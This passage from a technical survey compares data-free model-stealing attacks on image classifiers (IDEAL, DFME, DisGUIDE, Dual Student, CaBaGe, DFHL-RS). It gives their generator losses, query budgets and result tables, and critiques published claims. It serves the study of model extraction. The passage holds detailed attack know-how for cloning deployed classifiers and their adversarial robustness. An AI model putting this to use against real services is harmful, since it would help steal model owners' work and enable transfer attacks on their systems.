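2. The attacker draws 250 random vectors and 250 random class labels, generates 250 images, runs them through the clone with its weights frozen, and updates the generator. This step repeats five times by default.
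3. The attacker generates another 250 images and queries the victim once on each.
4. The attacker updates the clone with the cross-entropy loss, treating the victim's hard labels as the correct answers.

In step 2 the generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} \;=\; -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log C_{y_i}(x_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar{p}_k\log\bar{p}_k$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $y_i$ is the random label for image $x_i$, and $\bar{p}_k$ is the clone's probability for class $k$ averaged over the batch.

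The first term is the *confidence loss*. With ten classes, it is 2.30 if the clone gives every class the same probability and 0 if the clone is certain of the chosen label. The second is the *class-balance loss*. With the default $\lambda$ of 5, it contributes 0 if the whole batch falls into one class and −1.15 if the classes are even. The balance term would be redundant if the generator matched every label, since the random labels are already balanced, but Zhang and colleagues found that the clone's predictions favoured some classes.

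Both terms are needed because the clone's predictions can average out evenly across a batch even when it doesn't favor any class for any image. This happens if it gives every image a probability of 0.1 for each of the ten classes, a case the confidence loss rules out.

The published algorithm doesn't make clear how the generator can match its images to the labels. The generator receives only the random vector, and the algorithm draws new vectors and labels at every step. Without a consistent link between vectors and labels, the best the generator could do on average would be to make images that the clone doesn't clearly assign to any class. A working implementation would have to supply the label as an input or keep the same vector-label pairs for all five steps.

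The algorithm keeps no images from earlier epochs. Each label contributes to one update of the clone, and then the attacker discards it. The query budget is therefore just the batch size times the number of epochs:

$$Q = B \times E, \qquad 250{,}000 = 250 \times 1{,}000$$

A CIFAR-10 clone gets 1,000 updates in total. At the same batch size, one pass over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 200 updates, so the whole attack is as long as five passes of ordinary training. Storing the answers and training on them again would require no additional queries.

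### What IDEAL achieves with its budget

Zhang and colleagues tested IDEAL on seven datasets and ran DFME with the same budgets. The table gives one victim model for each dataset. The ImageNet subset has 12 classes, with images reduced to 64×64 pixels.

| Dataset | Queries | Victim | IDEAL clone | Clone ÷ victim | DFME clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25,000 | 99.27% | 96.32% | 0.97 | 62.86% |
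| Fashion-MNIST | 100,000 | 92.66% | 86.14% | 0.93 | 63.59% |
| SVHN | 100,000 | 95.28% | 87.65% | 0.92 | 64.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250,000 | 93.85% | 68.82% | 0.73 | 37.91% |
| ImageNet subset | 250,000 | 78.53% | 57.95% | 0.74 | 34.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 million | 89.45% | 36.96% | 0.41 | 20.01% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2 million | 64.53% | 27.95% | 0.43 | 17.64% |

IDEAL did much better than DFME at every budget in the table, but its clones came close to their victims only on digits and clothing. The CIFAR-100 clone got fewer than two images in five right, even with eight times the CIFAR-10 budget. (The victim's 89.45% is also surprisingly high for CIFAR-100, where the victims in Rosenthal and colleagues' work and in the DFMS-HL experiments scored 77% to 79%.)

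IDEAL's query budget on CIFAR-10 is 80 times smaller than DFME's, a reduction that is the product of three factors. Decoupling the generator contributes a factor of 1.4, because DFME uses 1.4 queries for every image it labels for the clone. IDEAL also labels about a fifth as many images per round and runs for 1,000 rounds instead of about 11,160. Most of the saving comes from stopping much sooner, and the clone is correspondingly worse, reaching 0.73 of its victim's accuracy compared with 0.92 for DFME.

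Decoupling may still make such an early stop worthwhile. With 250,000 queries, DFME can run about 139 rounds, which allow 139 generator updates based on rough gradients and about 700 clone updates. Its generator has hardly begun to learn when the queries run out. IDEAL makes 1,000 clone updates with the same budget and can update the generator as often as the attacker likes. The CIFAR-10 run made 10,000 generator updates.

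The comparison exaggerates IDEAL's lead because the victims returned hard labels, which DFME can't use well. With the victim's probabilities and the same 250,000 queries, Zhang and colleagues report 51.28% for DFME on CIFAR-10. In their abstract, they claim an improvement of 5.83 percentage points over DFME with 0.02 times its budget, based on 63.77% for IDEAL at 200,000 queries and 57.94% for DFME at 10 million. But Truong and colleagues reached 85% using DFME with soft labels and about 10 million queries, so the claim holds only against a much weaker run of DFME.

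Zhang and colleagues also write that earlier methods such as ZSDB3KD and DFME "may need more than 100 queries" per sample, which is true of ZSDB3KD but not of DFME. Each of Wang's boundary searches in ZSDB3KD takes at least about 100 queries. DFME at its default settings uses 1,792 queries for 1,536 images, or 1.17 per image. Even with ten random directions, the most that Truong and colleagues tried, an image in the generator step takes only 11 queries.

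### Which parts of IDEAL matter

Zhang and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time, with the same budgets as before:

| Version | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.32% | 86.91% | 68.82% | 57.95% |
| Without the class-balance loss | 95.76% | 83.21% | 62.68% | 54.31% |
| Without new generator weights each epoch | 95.26% | 80.53% | 55.32% | 51.25% |
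| Without the confidence loss | 15.21% | 12.48% | 10.68% | 9.84% |

Without the confidence loss, the CIFAR-10 clone was hardly better than guessing. Keeping the same generator throughout lowered the clone's accuracy by 13.5 points, which is consistent with an old generator producing repetitive samples. Keeping the same generator made much less difference on MNIST, but the method needed the confidence loss on every dataset.

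The number of generator steps per epoch matters almost as much. The default is five, but the CIFAR-10 result of 68.82% used ten:

| Generator steps | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 65.36% | 96.51% | 95.24% | 88.75% | 80.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.25% | 57.56% | 68.82% | 62.45% | 58.69% |

Too few steps leave the images close to an untrained generator's output, and too many fit them too closely to the clone. The clone's training accuracy on the generated CIFAR-10 images was 63.78% after ten steps and 100% after 50, so at 50 steps the victim's labels could correct almost nothing. This is an early sign of a general objection that the clone learns little from confident samples because it already classifies them correctly.

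The sensitivity is a practical problem for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues chose the number of steps by comparing accuracy on real test images, which a data-free attacker doesn't have. Using the default of five on CIFAR-10 would have lowered accuracy by 11 points, and trying several values would have multiplied the number of queries.

Another experiment, on SVHN, tested whether the generated images resemble the classes they are meant to represent. A classifier trained on them without the victim's labels scored 22.64% on real house numbers, while IDEAL's clone scored 87.65%. The images are evidently poor pictures of digits, and the clone learns mainly from how the victim labels them.

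### The Azure result

Zhang and colleagues also copied an MNIST classifier hosted on Microsoft Azure and report that the clone's accuracy passed 98% after 10,000 queries. This is hard to reconcile with their laboratory results, in which clones of MNIST victim models reached about 96% with 25,000 queries.

IDEAL's result also doesn't fit well with the earlier attack. Zhang, Li and colleagues put the example MNIST model from Azure's machine-learning tutorial online as a web service. That victim was 91.80% accurate, and their clone reached 89.11% after 9,200 queries. Both papers say they followed the set-up of an older attack, DaST. If they used the same victim, IDEAL's clone would have been over six points more accurate than the model that supplied all of its labels. IDEAL more likely attacked a more accurate victim, but the paper doesn't give the victim's accuracy. Either way, an MNIST model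 on a cloud server is an easy target, so the experiment is weak evidence about commercial classifiers.

### How much label diversity explains

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, argue that much of these attacks' success comes from covering the classes evenly. They took a CIFAR-10 victim with 93.0% accuracy, queried it with images from several sources, and measured the entropy of its predictions. Entropy is 0 if the victim puts every image in one class and 2.30 if its predictions cover all ten classes evenly.

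| Source of queries | Entropy | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 1.05 | 18.4% |
| SVHN | 1.10 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 32.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' generator | 1.95 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 92.5% |

Real faces worked worse than random noise, so realism alone isn't enough. The correlation with entropy is strong, but it doesn't establish that diversity causes the improvement. The CIFAR sets also look most like the victim's training data, so their results could be due to either diversity or that similarity. The generated images are better evidence for diversity because they produced an accurate clone without looking like CIFAR photographs.

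The generator in that experiment has a single goal, the same entropy term as in DFMS-HL, computed on the clone. It has no discriminator, reference images or confidence loss. The attack uses soft labels and DFME's $\ell_1$ loss to train the clone, with one generator update for every five clone updates. Liu and colleagues compared it with other attacks on the same victim, each with 20 million queries:

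| Attack | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| DFME | 86.9% | 89.3% |
| DFMS-SL, with drawn shapes | 89.6% | 92.6% |
| Diversity loss alone | 88.5% | 92.1% |

Both decoupled attacks did slightly better than DFME, which again suggests that replacing the victim with the clone doesn't harm the generator, at least with this many queries. The discriminator and the shapes added only about one point of accuracy, and they raised training time from 3,596 seconds for the simpler attack to over 10,000 for DFMS-SL. Liu and colleagues report that their attack's advantage is clearest below 10 million queries, but acknowledge that diversity isn't the only factor, because DFME does well with images of fairly low entropy.

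These results seem to contradict IDEAL's. Without its confidence loss, IDEAL also relies on a class-balance loss alone, and its CIFAR-10 clone scored 10.68% instead of 88.5%. At least three differences could explain this: Liu and colleagues have 80 times as many queries, get soft labels, and keep the same generator throughout. Each new generator in IDEAL has only a few steps to learn from a clone that may at first give nearly equal probabilities to every class, which would put the balance loss close to its minimum and leave almost no gradient. Neither paper tests these explanations, so the confidence loss may be essential only when labels are hard and queries are few.

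Another of Liu and colleagues' experiments supports the same conclusion. They replaced the entropy of the batch average with the average entropy of the individual images, which rewards images for which the clone's prediction is uncertain. This is nearly the opposite of IDEAL's confidence loss, but the attack still worked almost as well as the original.

Their tests also suggest that the KL loss harms the clone's training as well as the generator's. Truong and colleagues attributed DFME's poor results with this loss to vanishing gradients in the generator. In Liu and colleagues' attack, the generator never uses the KL loss, but switching the clone's loss from $\ell_1$ to KL still lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 75.8%, about as large a drop as in DFME. DFMS-SL was much less sensitive and still reached 88.40% with the KL loss.

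## Using disagreement between two clones to choose queries

DFMS-HL and IDEAL dropped DFME's goal of finding images on which the clone and the victim disagree. Two attacks from 2023, DisGUIDE and Dual Student, have a similar goal but don't query the victim to train the generator. The attacker trains two clones instead of one, and trains the generator to make images on which the clones disagree. Both clones learn from the same labelled images, so the second clone adds computing time but no queries.

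### Why disagreement is useful, and what it misses

If two clones give different answers for an image, they can't both match the victim. At least one of them has something to learn from the victim's label. Beetham and colleagues, who developed Dual Student, express this with the triangle inequality:

$$\|C_1(x)-C_2(x)\| \;\le\; \|C_1(x)-V(x)\| + \|C_2(x)-V(x)\|$$

The attacker can compute the disagreement between the two clones, but can't compute their combined error without querying the victim. The combined error is always at least as large as the disagreement, so if the clones disagree strongly on an image, their combined error on it must also be large.

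The reverse doesn't hold. Both clones can be confident that an image shows a cat when the victim would label it "truck". The left side is then zero and the right side is large, so the generator isn't rewarded for making such an image, though it may still make some by chance. DFME trains its generator to find such mistakes, because it compares the clone with the victim itself.

DisGUIDE (Rosenthal et al.) acknowledges that the clones could end up agreeing completely on wrong answers. This didn't happen in the paper's experiments, and it suggests restarting the attack if it does. The only protection is that the clones start from different random weights. They train on the same images and labels in the same order, so the only other differences between them come from small numerical variations in how the software runs.

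### DisGUIDE's loss

Rosenthal and colleagues measure disagreement by the standard deviation of the clones' probabilities, averaged over the $N$ images in a batch and the $K$ classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_D \;=\; -\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{SD}\big(C_{1,k}(x_i),\,C_{2,k}(x_i)\big)$$

The minus sign is there because training minimises the loss. The formula also works for more than two clones. With two, the standard deviation is just half the difference between their probabilities. (Some software uses a formula that gives a result 1.41 times larger, and Rosenthal and colleagues don't specify which they mean.)

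Here is the loss for four images and three classes, with probabilities in the order cat, dog, truck:

| Image | Clone 1 | Clone 2 | Standard deviations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | −0.167 |
| B | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.133 |
| C | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

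The method is designed for cases like image A, where one clone predicts "cat" and the other "dog". Image B scores almost as well, although both clones predict "cat". With soft labels, at least one clone's probabilities must still be wrong because they differ. With hard labels, the guarantee is weaker because the victim may return "cat", which both clones already predicted. Both clones are undecided on image C, so they would learn from any label, but the loss does not reward it. The method also misses image D, from which the clones would learn the most if the victim labels it "truck".

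DisGUIDE's generator also has to cover the classes evenly, for which it borrows the entropy term from DFMS-HL:

$$\mathcal{L}_G \;=\; \mathcal{L}_D + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k\log\omega_k$$

where $\omega_k$ is the probability of class $k$ averaged over the batch and both clones. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for CIFAR-100. For a batch made up entirely of copies of image A, the averages are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the sum is −0.95, and the total loss at $\lambda = 0.2$ is −0.167 − 0.190 = −0.357. A batch of copies of image D would score only −0.079.

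The balance term, which rewards covering the classes evenly, can lower the loss more than disagreement can. With ten classes, disagreement can lower the loss by at most 0.1, when each clone is certain of a different class, while the balance term can lower it by up to 0.46. With 100 classes, the limits are 0.01 and 0.18. Disagreement probably matters most once the batches are fairly even, because the balance term then has almost no gradient.

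### The training loop

DisGUIDE alternates between two phases until the budget runs out:

1. The attacker freezes both clones, generates 256 images, computes the loss from the clones' answers and updates the generator once. This takes no queries.
2. The attacker generates another 256 images, queries the victim once on each and updates both clones. Both then train on three more batches of stored images and labels, which also takes no queries.

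The attacker turns one in eight generated images grey, because Sanyal and colleagues found that this improved class coverage in their own synthetic data. A budget of 20 million queries allows about 78,000 rounds.

The attacker ends up with an ensemble that classifies an image by adding the two clones' probabilities and taking the class with the highest total, so every prediction requires running both networks. Keeping only one clone avoids this but lowers accuracy, on average, by between 0.07 points (CIFAR-10, soft labels) and 1.49 points (CIFAR-100, hard labels). Combining the clones helps only when they make different mistakes, so these small drops suggest that by the end of training they make largely the same mistakes on test images.

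### DisGUIDE's results

With soft labels and 20 million queries, DisGUIDE's clones reached 94.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.54% for the victim. With hard labels and 8 million queries, they reached 87.93%. Most of this drop comes from the hard labels rather than the smaller budget, since a soft-label run with 8 million queries reached 93.36%.

On CIFAR-100, with 10 million queries, DisGUIDE reached 69.47% accuracy with soft labels and 62.04% with hard labels. With hard labels and the same budget, DFMS-HL reached 43.56% using drawn shapes and 72.83% using CIFAR-10 photographs, so disagreement made up for much, but not all, of the missing image data. DisGUIDE's 62.04% is for a ResNet-18 victim, the same architecture as the clones, and it fell to 58.72% for a ResNet-34 victim.

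Rosenthal and colleagues also recorded when DisGUIDE first matched the final accuracy of earlier attacks:

| Setting | Accuracy to match | Earlier budget | DisGUIDE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft | 88.10% (DFME) | 20 million | 3.13 million | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, soft | 91.24% (DFMS-SL) | 20 million | 7.01 million | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, hard | 84.51% (DFMS-HL) | 8 million | 4.02 million | 50% |
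| CIFAR-100, hard | 43.56% (DFMS-HL) | 10 million | 3.87 million | 61% |

DisGUIDE needs 50% to 65% fewer queries than the strongest earlier attack in each setting. The comparison somewhat favours DisGUIDE, because it counts DisGUIDE's queries only until it first reached a given score, but counts the other attack's whole budget. An attack whose accuracy levelled off early may have come close to its final score with far fewer queries.

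It is unclear how much of DisGUIDE's improvement comes from disagreement. DisGUIDE adds a second clone, stored samples and grey images together, and Rosenthal and colleagues report no run without the disagreement loss. The grey images alone could explain much of its hard-label lead on CIFAR-10. Without them, its accuracy was 85.54% ± 2.47 points, which can't be distinguished from DFMS-HL's 84.51%.

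### Dual Student and the victim's gradient

Dual Student is a cleaner test because it changes little in DFME besides replacing the victim with a second clone in the generator's loss. The generator maximises the $\ell_1$ distance between the two clones' outputs. Dual Student keeps DFME's schedule of five clone updates for each generator update, and it has no balance term or stored samples.

Beetham and colleagues present the second clone as a way to approximate the victim's gradient. In their experiments they had the victim's weights, so they could compute the true gradient, which DFME tries to estimate, and compare both methods with it. The gradient from the two clones was closer to the true gradient than DFME's estimate was, with both soft and hard labels. However, DFME's estimate is a weak baseline because its single random direction is almost perpendicular to the true gradient.

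With soft labels and 20 million queries, Dual Student reached 91.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with DFME's 88.10%. Dropping the generator's queries cuts each round to 5/7 as many queries as before. The comparison below separates that reduction from any improvement in the images. Its third column is 5/7 of DFME's query total.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | DFME queries | Of which labels for the clone | Dual Student queries |
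|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.89 million | 3.49 million | 3.57 million |
| 80% | 7.02 million | 5.01 million | 5.54 million |
| 85% | 11.56 million | 8.26 million | 6.43 million |

Up to 80% accuracy, the clones needed slightly more labelled images than DFME's clone, so the whole saving came from not using queries to train the generator. They needed fewer only at 85%. Disagreement between clones thus seems to help late in the attack, when the clones are good enough for their differences to reveal real gaps in what they have learned.

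An experiment with DFMS-HL fits this pattern. Beetham and colleagues took a finished DFMS-HL clone, paired it with an untrained one and ran Dual Student for another million queries. Hard-label accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.61% to 85.06%. They don't report how much another million queries of DFMS-HL would have added.

On its own, Dual Student performs poorly with hard labels and with many classes. At 20 million queries, it reached 78.72% on CIFAR-10 with hard labels, and on CIFAR-100 it reached 45.32% with soft labels and 9.77% with hard labels. Beetham and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 results to the lack of a balance term, without which the generator can neglect classes that are hard to produce. DisGUIDE's much better CIFAR-100 results support that explanation, although its stored samples probably helped too.

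*Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defences, reports results for both attacks against undefended victims that return soft labels. On ImageNet, with 20 million queries and a victim with 62.08% accuracy, DisGUIDE reached 61.64% and Dual Student 45.88%. The paper's CIFAR figures for DisGUIDE match the originally published ones to two decimal places, so they probably don't come from independent runs.

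### Choosing or altering images before the query

A generator trained for disagreement still makes many images on which the clones agree. Generating images uses no queries, so the attacker can make more than the budget allows and query only the most useful ones. In 2024, Yang, Chen and colleagues published DualCOS, which combines two clones with this kind of selection. It also has steps to make the generated images more varied and to make fuller use of each sample. They report that its advantage in accuracy and query efficiency is greatest with hard labels and many classes.

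Another option is to alter each image after generating it. Yang, Yin and colleagues (*KOEnsAttack*, 2025) argue that training a generator with a disagreement loss explores the input space poorly, especially when the generator has other goals as well. They train the generator only for diversity, then change each image in small steps that increase the disagreement between the two clones. An extra term in the clones' loss keeps them from becoming too similar. The attack uses hard labels, with 3 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 4 million for CIFAR-100.

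Their tests isolate the effect of disagreement better than DisGUIDE's do, though they measure how often adversarial examples succeed, not how accurate the clone is. With diversity alone, 49.0% of adversarial examples designed to produce a particular wrong answer succeeded against a CIFAR-10 victim. Moving the images towards disagreement raised the success rate to 93.7%, while the term that keeps the clones different raised it only to 55.4%.

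### CaBaGe

*CaBaGe*, by two of DisGUIDE's authors and two new colleagues, keeps DisGUIDE's two clones and its generator loss and changes three things:

- **Several generators.** Eight generators each make an eighth of every batch. If one makes too many images of a class, the others can compensate. Splitting the batch means that the eight take no more computation than one.
- **Filtering.** The attacker generates 1,000 images and queries only 250. These are the images with the most disagreement within each class, in equal numbers per class as the clones see it. If a class has too few images, half of the gap goes to the remaining images with the most disagreement and half to randomly chosen ones.
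- **Balanced storage.** The attacker stores answered images separately for each class and draws equally from every class for retraining. When a class's storage is full, easy images are the likeliest to go.

At DisGUIDE's budgets, CaBaGe improved on it in all four settings. Every victim in this table is a ResNet-34 and every clone a ResNet-18:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, soft | CIFAR-10, hard | CIFAR-100, soft | CIFAR-100, hard |
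|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual Student | 91.34% (20 million) | 78.72% (20 million) | 45.32% (20 million) | 9.77% (20 million) |
| DisGUIDE | 94.02% (20 million) | 87.93% (8 million) | 69.47% (10 million) | 58.72% (10 million) |
| CaBaGe | 94.36% (20 million) | 89.28% (8 million) | 75.96% (10 million) | 64.45% (10 million) |

CaBaGe matched DisGUIDE's soft-label result on CIFAR-100 after 2.43 million queries, 76% fewer than DisGUIDE used. Some of that reduction may come from a different clone loss, since with soft labels CaBaGe compares recovered logits, as DFME does, while DisGUIDE compares probabilities. On CIFAR-10, CaBaGe needed 16.04 million queries to match the result DisGUIDE reached with 20 million, and it did so just after the attack lowered its learning rate for the second time. An attacker planning a smaller budget would lower the rate sooner, so 16.04 million is a poor estimate of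 the number of queries required.

The filter is the most direct use of disagreement in CaBaGe, but the evidence that it helps is weak. The CaBaGe team added the three parts one at a time in 17 hard-label experiments with small budgets. Adding the generators raised average accuracy in 14 of them, though this step may also include extra generator training. Adding the filter raised average accuracy in 8 and lowered it in 9. The team justifies the filter partly by its more consistent results between runs.

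### What happens with small budgets

The same team ran DisGUIDE, CaBaGe and IDEAL with IDEAL's budgets and hard labels, and found that IDEAL's code undercounts its queries. The code flips stored images at random, and for the CIFAR sets also shifts them, then queries the victim on the altered versions without counting them. Each CIFAR image has 162 possible versions (nine vertical shifts, nine horizontal shifts and two orientations). The true number of queries depends on how often the code reused each image, but it could be far above the stated 250,000. The team removed the alterations and ran IDEAL again:

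| Dataset | Queries | IDEAL, published | IDEAL, corrected | DisGUIDE | CaBaGe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25,000 | 96.32% | 86.40% | 91.23% | 94.49% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100,000 | 86.14% | 35.20% | 54.47% | 81.45% |
| SVHN | 100,000 | 87.65% | 72.60% | 75.83% | 78.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250,000 | 68.82% | 20.40% | 18.05% | 26.03% |
| ImageNet subset | 250,000 | 57.95% | 20.50% | 31.01% | 37.04% |
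| CIFAR-100 | 2 million | 36.96% | 7.94% | 32.65% | 43.75% |

The corrected figures come from single runs and may be somewhat too low, because an attacker could train on altered images with the original labels without making more queries. The CIFAR-100 victim models also differed. Even so, IDEAL's 80-fold saving on CIFAR-10 can't be accepted as reported, and none of the three attacks produced a useful CIFAR-10 clone from 250,000 hard labels.

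One of these experiments may show the blind spot in practice. Against a simple MNIST network, DisGUIDE scored exactly 11.35% in every run, the same as a classifier that labels every test digit "1". Two clones that always give the same answer never disagree, so the generator would have had no disagreement to learn from. Other training failures could produce the same score, but CaBaGe reached 57.13% against the same victim, and balanced storage alone raised DisGUIDE's score to 48.58%.

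## Querying near the decision boundary and reusing samples

DisGUIDE and Dual Student look for images on which two clones disagree. An attacker with only one clone can instead look for images whose top two classes get similar probabilities from that clone, such as 50% cat and 50% dog. These images lie close to the clone's decision boundary, and several attacks alter their images to move them toward it before querying the victim. Other attacks save queries by training the clone on each answer more than once.

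### Why a confident sample teaches little

Suppose the victim returns hard labels and the clone assigns an image a probability of 0.99 for "cat". If the victim returns "cat", the cross-entropy loss is only 0.01 and the clone hardly changes. If the clone had assigned 0.5 to "cat" and 0.5 to "dog", either label would give a loss of 0.69. The gradient with respect to the returned class's logit is the clone's probability for that class minus 1, so its magnitude is 50 times larger in the second case.

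If the victim answers "cat" for 99% of the images that the clone rates at 0.99 for "cat", each answer carries 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when two answers are equally likely.

Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the victim answers "cat" below some threshold and "dog" above it. An attacker would need on the order of a million random queries to locate the threshold to within a millionth, but only 20 if each query were the midpoint of the range where the threshold could still be. The boundary of an image classifier is a surface in thousands of dimensions, so an attacker can't keep halving the uncertainty there. But in both cases, the clone usually already predicts the victim's answers far from any boundary.

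The argument assumes that the clone's boundary is roughly in the right place. Early in an attack it isn't, and the clone may be confidently wrong about large groups of images. An attacker who queries only the images the clone is undecided about won't find these mistakes. Attacks with two clones have the same problem.

Earlier experiments give the argument mixed support. IDEAL's clones became less accurate when too many generator steps produced images that the clone already classified correctly, but Liu and colleagues saw no benefit from rewarding images for which the clone's predictions were uncertain. Their victim returned soft labels, which may explain the result. A soft label partly indicates how close an image is to the boundary, so the attacker has less to gain from querying right next to it.

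### High-entropy and uncertain examples

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, use *high-entropy examples*, which are images altered until the clone spreads its probability over several classes. With $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ for the entropy of a single prediction $p$, the attacker starts from a generated image and repeats the update

$$x_{t+1} \;=\; x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} H(C(x_t))\big)$$

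The sign function keeps only the direction in which each pixel value should move, so every value changes by $\alpha$ at each step. Yuan and colleagues take ten steps with $\alpha$ = 0.03, which can change a value by at most 0.3. The gradient comes from the clone, so these steps require no queries.

High-entropy examples are a variation on *uncertain examples*, which Li and colleagues had introduced in an attack called BEST. Uncertain examples have a fixed target, the distribution $Y$ that gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$:

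$$x_{t+1} \;=\; \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big[x_t - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(C(x_t)\,\|\,Y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ limits how far any pixel value can move from where it started.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the fixed target draws uncertain examples to the small part of the boundary where all the classes meet, while high-entropy examples can stop between two or three similar classes. To illustrate this, they trained a small network on points in a plane from four classes, then moved points by each rule for up to ten steps. The uncertain examples gathered where all four classes met, while the high-entropy examples spread along the boundaries.

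The two printed formulas can't explain this difference. The divergence of a prediction from the uniform distribution is $\log K - H(p)$, so lowering it is exactly the same as raising the entropy. Only the limit $\Pi_\epsilon$ distinguishes the rules, and Yuan and colleagues removed it for the experiment in the plane. The likeliest explanation is that their code computes the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Y\|C(x))$, as the standard function in the PyTorch library does when the clone's prediction is its first argument. The two rules then really do differ. The table shows how strongly each would raise or lower the logits of a four-class clone:

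| Clone's probability | Raising the entropy | Lowering the reversed divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | −0.230 | −0.650 |
| 0.090 | +0.184 | +0.160 |
| 0.009 | +0.039 | +0.241 |
| 0.001 | +0.007 | +0.249 |

Raising the entropy mainly favours the second most likely class, which moves the image towards the nearest boundary. Lowering the reversed divergence favours the least likely classes most, which moves the image towards the point where all the class regions meet. With enough steps, both rules would push the class probabilities towards equality, so high-entropy examples end up near the nearest boundary partly because the attacker stops early.

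### Copying a robust classifier

Yuan and colleagues' attack, DFHL-RS, is meant to copy the victim's resistance to adversarial examples as well as its accuracy. The victims are classifiers whose owners used *adversarial training*, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This takes much more computation than ordinary training, so the resulting classifier is more worth stealing. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on unaltered test images, and *robust accuracy* is accuracy on the same images altered to fool the classifier.

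They first compared ways of making queries with real images, using 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-100 to copy a robust CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of the clone | 34.22% | 22.58% |
| Querying adversarial examples | 34.76% | 20.32% |
| Querying uncertain examples | 43.98% | 15.78% |
| Querying high-entropy examples | 49.38% | 19.60% |

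High-entropy examples gave the best clean accuracy and kept most of the robustness. A further test with a smaller clone, MobileNetV2, suggests that the gain in robustness came mostly from removing the limit on pixel changes, and only slightly from the entropy objective. Restoring the limit lowered robust accuracy from 18.98% to 15.90%, while returning to the objective for uncertain examples lowered it only to 18.26%.

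The full attack uses no real images. For CIFAR-10, each of its 300 epochs has two stages:

1. The attacker draws 256 random vectors and 256 random class labels, then updates the vectors and a temporary generator ten times so that the clone assigns each image to its label. A class-balance loss keeps the batch varied. The attacker stores the final 256 images and discards the generator. This stage takes no queries.
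2. The attacker draws 256 images from everything stored so far, alters them with crops, noise, flips and rotations, and turns them into high-entropy examples. The attacker then queries the victim once on each and updates the clone with the hard labels. This stage repeats 500 times.

Like IDEAL, the first stage of DFHL-RS aims for images that the clone classifies confidently. But DFHL-RS keeps each vector paired with its label through all ten updates, which IDEAL's published algorithm doesn't do. It also moves the images to the boundary before querying the victim. This seems to make the number of generator steps less important. Between 3 and 20 steps, DFHL-RS's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 75.39% and 77.86%, while IDEAL's reported accuracy more than doubled between 3 and 10 steps.

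Yuan and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and compared their method with alternatives that changed only the second stage. The table also includes BEST, which had real images to work with:

| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 82.57% | 47.91% | 56.76% | 26.84% |
| DFHL-RS | 77.86% | 39.51% | 51.94% | 19.30% |
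| With uncertain examples | 74.24% | 34.41% | 39.25% | 14.94% |
| With adversarial examples | 67.78% | 27.89% | 37.76% | 12.77% |
| With adversarial training | 36.15% | 11.43% | 20.22% | 8.74% |
| BEST | 67.31% | 28.33% | 28.33% | 14.59% |

The CIFAR-10 clone was 4.71 points less accurate than its victim on clean images and 8.40 points less accurate under attack. High-entropy examples did better than uncertain ones on both datasets, by nearly 13 points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. This fits the junction explanation, because a point where 100 classes meet is even less typical of the boundary than one where ten meet.

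The table lacks an important control, in which the attacker queries the stored images unaltered and then trains the clone in the ordinary way. The results therefore show that high-entropy examples work better than other altered images, but not how much accuracy the attacker gains by moving images to the boundary.

A more robust victim doesn't always produce a more robust clone. Yuan and colleagues also attacked a larger victim, a Wide ResNet with 52.14% robust accuracy. Its clone reached only 36.55%, less than the clone of the less robust victim in the table.

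Adversarial examples made with the DFHL-RS clone succeeded against the robust CIFAR-10 victim 24.59% of the time at the standard limit on pixel changes, compared with 14.52% for DFMS-HL's clone and about 10% for MAZE's. An attacker who knew the victim's weights would have succeeded 31.25% of the time with the same method, so the DFHL-RS clone gave most of the benefit of that knowledge.

### What DFHL-RS reuses

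Wang and Luan write in their survey that DFHL-RS reuses high-entropy examples "to reduce costs". It doesn't reduce the number of queries. The attacker stores images without labels, alters them afresh every time, and queries the victim on each new version:

$$Q \;=\; 300 \text{ epochs} \times 256 \text{ images} \times 500 \text{ steps} \;=\; 38.4 \text{ million}$$

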